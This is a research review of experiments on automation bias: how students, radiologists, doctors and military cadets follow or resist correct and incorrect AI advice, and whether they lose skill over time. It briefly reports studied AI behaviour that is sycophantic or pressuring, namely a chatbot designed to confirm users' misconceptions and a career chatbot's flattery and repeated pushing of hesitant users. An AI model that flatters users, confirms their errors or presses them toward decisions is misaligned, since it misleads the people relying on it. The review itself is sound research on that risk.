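Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, come closest to testing selective correction, in which a chatbot disagrees only when the user is wrong. They asked 24 students to find the faults in two machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot confirmed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The researchers designed the two to behave alike when students had no misconceptions. With the second chatbot, students corrected more of their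 false beliefs, performed better and relied less on bad advice. Yet 71% of them noticed no difference between the two, and they rated both as equally helpful and reliable. So a chatbot can correct users selectively without losing their approval. But the researchers had given the system the solutions, so it could reliably detect when a student was wrong. A chatbot that relied on its own confidence would sometimes "correct" people who were right.

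Asking questions avoids that risk and leaves the conclusion to the user, but studies of this approach have had mixed results. In the group-discussion study by Li and colleagues, a chatbot's questions improved the quality of later debate. Recchia and colleagues, however, found that a list of questions did not help people judge an AI's answers. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) uses questions about people's assumptions and the limits of their knowledge to make them more willing to accept that they may be wrong. This helps only if they come to doubt their false beliefs more than their true ones.

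The career chatbot shows how questions can become a form of pressure. In the original trial, some people talked to the chatbot for four days while others answered nearly the same questions in writing. In the larger of its two studies, chatbot users ended slightly less committed to a career and slightly more doubtful. Nepal and colleagues found no link between the chatbot's flattery and any outcome. But the chatbot asked again when people hesitated over a decision, whereas the written form asked only once. The people the chatbot pressed most ended up with the most doubt, though this doesn't prove that the pressure caused it, because the chatbot may have pressed them because they were already unsure. The researchers recommend limiting such demands for a decision and accepting a person's choice not to make one.

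None of these experiments compares all three approaches on the same questions with known answers, so they can't show which one best helps people correct their errors without giving up their correct answers. For now, users can avoid some of the problem by following *Judge first, then ask*, which advises them to write down their own answer and then ask the AI without revealing it. Whether the AI then agrees or disagrees, it is at least not reacting to their answer.

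## Do the findings hold for professionals and over time?

Most of the people in these experiments were students or paid volunteers who spent less than an hour with an AI, on cases that had no consequences for anyone. A radiologist or an army officer knows the work better, is accountable for the result, and may use the same system for years. Experience gives people more evidence of their own to weigh against wrong advice, but it could also make them more confident when they are wrong. Years of use could teach them where a system fails, or make them less likely to check its advice.

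### Reviews disagree about expertise

The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covered 45 studies of health professionals, 34 of which examined expertise. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Of the ten studies that recorded what clinicians did with the advice, five found that experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did, and five found no clear relationship. Agreeing less often helps only when the advice is wrong, and just two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. The studies also defined "expert" differently, with some comparing qualified doctors with students and others comparing specialists with other doctors.

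Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found similar contradictions in studies of AI systems that explain their output. Even among systems that offered one recommendation for the user to accept or reject, one study found automation bias in experts and another did not. They attribute these contradictions to vague task descriptions, tasks without a realistic context, and too little testing with intended users. They also report that experts rely less on explanations of single recommendations because they can read the underlying data themselves. A study of laypeople who need the explanation may therefore poorly predict how a doctor would use the same system.

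### Radiologists and wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known experiment on experts, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

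| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with right advice | Rated correctly with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these scans wrong. The researchers did not test how radiologists performed without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, so the drop in accuracy reflects both the loss of good advice and the harm from bad advice. If the most experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the scans correctly without AI, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, not the 37 in the table.

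A 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez also describes did include a comparison without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The missed cancers were errors of omission, like those students made in the flight simulator when the automated aid gave no alert. The study was small, and the researchers chose cases with far more AI errors than readers would normally see.

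Experts may find false alarms easier to resist. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless spot, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% with or without AI. Each group did only 30 such readings, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general. But it fits the earlier pattern that people resist wrong advice better when they can check it. An expert can inspect a marked spot and recognise a harmless variation, whereas a BI-RADS rating is partly a matter of judgment.

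Radiologists who change their minds after seeing an AI's output sometimes look again and sometimes simply defer to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their ratings. They said about equally often that the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Something similar may have happened to the pathologists whose mistaken estimates matched an AI's.

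### When the patients are real

Only two of the 45 studies in the scoping review took place in real clinics. In the laboratory, radiologists know that no patient will suffer if they miss something, which may make them less careful. None of the experiments above varied only the stakes, so the size of this effect is unknown.

In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in routine breast screening to be screened with or without AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. The reading workload fell by 44% with AI. If AI had caused radiologists to overlook many cancers, more should have surfaced between screening rounds in the AI group. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

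The reader experiments show that an AI's errors can mislead radiologists, but not how much harm those errors do in practice. The Swedish trial did not measure that harm separately either. Radiologists in the trial may have missed some cancers because the AI didn't flag them, but the overall figures would not show this if the AI helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss.

### Cadets and civilians

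Future officers might resist wrong advice better than the public because they train for high-stakes decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as belonging to their own side or the enemy's. In most trials they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

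Cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of the trials with advice, compared with 11.6% for the public. The paper's summary table gives higher figures, 14% and 23%, but the ratio between the groups is similar. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). These figures combine AI and human advisers, which cadets treated similarly. The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the testing information as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A good test record is a sensible reason to trust an adviser, but in this experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

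In the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. In a statistical model limited to wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures probably don't measure under-reliance in either group, because they seem to include trials where someone was right, saw the AI agree and kept their answer. The cadets' figures cover 516 trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice. The AI should have contradicted cadets in only about half of these, since there were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time. The similar rates therefore may not mean that cadets were better at avoiding only one of the two errors.

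It is also unclear why cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. In the practice round, cadets got 77% of the aircraft right, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing. People who can't do a task have little reason to defend their answers. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age and sex, but the public took part in 2022, when fewer people had used AI, and the cadets took part in 2025. The researchers accept that they can't prove military training made the difference.

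Professionals with general training in AI can still show automation bias. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases and could consult a language model. Those whose model made serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose model did not. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the model's errors.

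### Choosing a treatment next to the AI's

Experts can also use advice without adopting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 228 American critical-care doctors chose treatments for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The options formed a grid, with the amount of fluid along one side and the number of drugs to raise blood pressure along the other. A panel of five specialists had judged which options were best for each patient.

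Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the best options in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for doctors without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. But they clearly did better than if they had followed the AI every time, which would have given only 31.8%. Doctors who saw several options to consider, or a list of options to avoid, did no better than doctors without AI.

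The single recommendation also changed how often doctors chose neighbouring treatments, which differed from it by one step in either fluid or drugs:

| Choice | Without AI | With one recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment the AI recommended | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| A neighbouring treatment, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| A neighbouring treatment, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

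Taken alone, the rise in the last row could be due to chance, but the contrast between good and poor advice is statistically clear. The researchers call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that poor recommendations made doctors reconsider the case. Some of the benefit may have come about another way. When the advice was poor, the best treatments were mostly close to the recommended one, so a doctor could have improved by moving part of the way towards it without working out what was wrong with it. Doctors were also about as likely to adopt the exact recommendation when it was poor as when it was good.

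Most of the measures in this field don't capture this kind of influence. A doctor who moved one step towards the AI would count as having rejected its advice under both the switching rate and RAIR. For decisions that involve amounts, researchers need a measure closer to the weight of advice.

### Errors people keep after the AI has gone

Advice may also affect judgments that people later make alone. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. AI systems amplified biases in human judgments, and people who interacted with those systems became more biased themselves. The effect was larger than when people interacted with other people, partly because of how participants viewed AI.

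In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning could prevent people from adopting an AI's errors. Participants classified tissue images for a fictitious disease by whether they contained more dark or light cells. They judged 60 images with AI recommendations and then 25 alone. The AI always misclassified images with a 60–40 mix of colours and classified all the others correctly.

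In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, with 198 online participants, half read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the images on which the AI had been wrong:

| Information about the AI | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
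|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: none | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment: none | 30% | 28% |

Both kinds of warning reduced errors, and in the first experiment this did not make people less accurate where the AI was right. The evidence that warnings prevent lasting effects is weaker. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ detectably after the AI was removed. In the second, people who had read the warning made fewer errors overall, and the gap between the groups was about the same before and after the AI was removed.

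The unwarned group in the second experiment still got 28% of these images wrong when working alone, but made few errors on the mirror-image type, which the AI had classified correctly. The third experiment added a group who never had AI advice. This group made fewer errors than people who had used the AI, even those who had been warned.

People adopted the AI's errors even when they knew it was fallible. In the first experiment, students with no information about its accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, but they did not always use that knowledge on the images where it mattered. Warnings made no detectable difference to how people classified new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The solo test followed immediately, so it shows only that the errors lasted for minutes.

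### Do doctors lose skill?

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed doctors in Polish hospitals for longer. They studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

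That is a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. It looks like deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use, but the researchers could not randomly assign the software and had no comparison group without access to it. The patients may have changed, or detection may have fallen for some other reason during those months. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to the prompts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used such software.

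Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They recorded how often doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors. After it was removed, neither group's results differed detectably from before. The apparent improvement among less experienced doctors almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

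The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did not find more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian study counted only larger growths, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

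The margin of error is also wide. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with detection having fallen to as low as about 23% or risen to as high as about 31%. The less experienced doctors had well over a year more colonoscopy experience by the last phase, so improvement from practice could have hidden some loss. A three-year study that Pedersen and colleagues cite also found no decline in detection without AI, but it has the same weakness.

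### Reflection aids in daily work

In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that researchers have tested remedies for automation bias, such as cognitive forcing and other aids to reflection, mostly in single sessions. An aid that works in the first hour may fail later, because people who see the same question every day can learn to answer it without thinking. The same could happen with Vicente and Matute's warnings, which participants read only once, at the start of a short task.

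In one longer study that de Jong cites, logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system over time even though they recognised its flaws. In another, whether chess players improved depended on how they chose to use AI feedback. But the studies of trust did not measure whether people could still reason well alone, and someone may rely on an AI appropriately for years while becoming less able to work without it.

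Reflection aids could even contribute to the problem. A doctor who questions a diagnosis only when the software prompts it may stop doing so if the hospital changes its software. The aids may also suit some people better than others. Studies that de Jong cites found that cognitive forcing worked best for people who enjoy demanding thought. Experienced professionals may find it tedious. Pausing for 20 seconds on each of 100 cases also adds 33 minutes to a working day, which an employer who rewards speed may not accept.

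### What a long trial would have to measure

A trial that could settle these questions would randomly assign professionals to work without AI, with immediate advice, or with advice and an aid to reflection. It would last for months and measure at least the following:

- Accuracy without AI, tested at the start, at intervals while people are still using the system, and again after its removal. Testing at both later stages would show whether any loss fades, which could explain the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results.
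- First and final answers on a sample of cases with known outcomes, so that researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR and count shared errors. For treatments and other graded choices, they should also record partial moves towards the advice.
- Whether people return to the evidence after a disagreement, and whether they do so less often as the months pass.
- Confidence in each answer given without AI, to see whether people still know which of their judgments to doubt.
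- Performance without the reflection aid, to find out whether people have acquired the habit or only respond to the prompt.

A good AI would make too few errors to study in ordinary work alone. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, a doctor who judges 1,000 cases will see 20 wrong answers, and might have judged only 14 of those cases correctly before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers can't plant bad advice in the care of real patients, but they could add archived cases with known outcomes to the periodic tests.

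The trial would also need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 25%, and more because results from the same doctor tend to be alike. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed just over 1,000 in each phase. Developers may update the software before the trial ends, so researchers would need to record which version produced each piece of advice.
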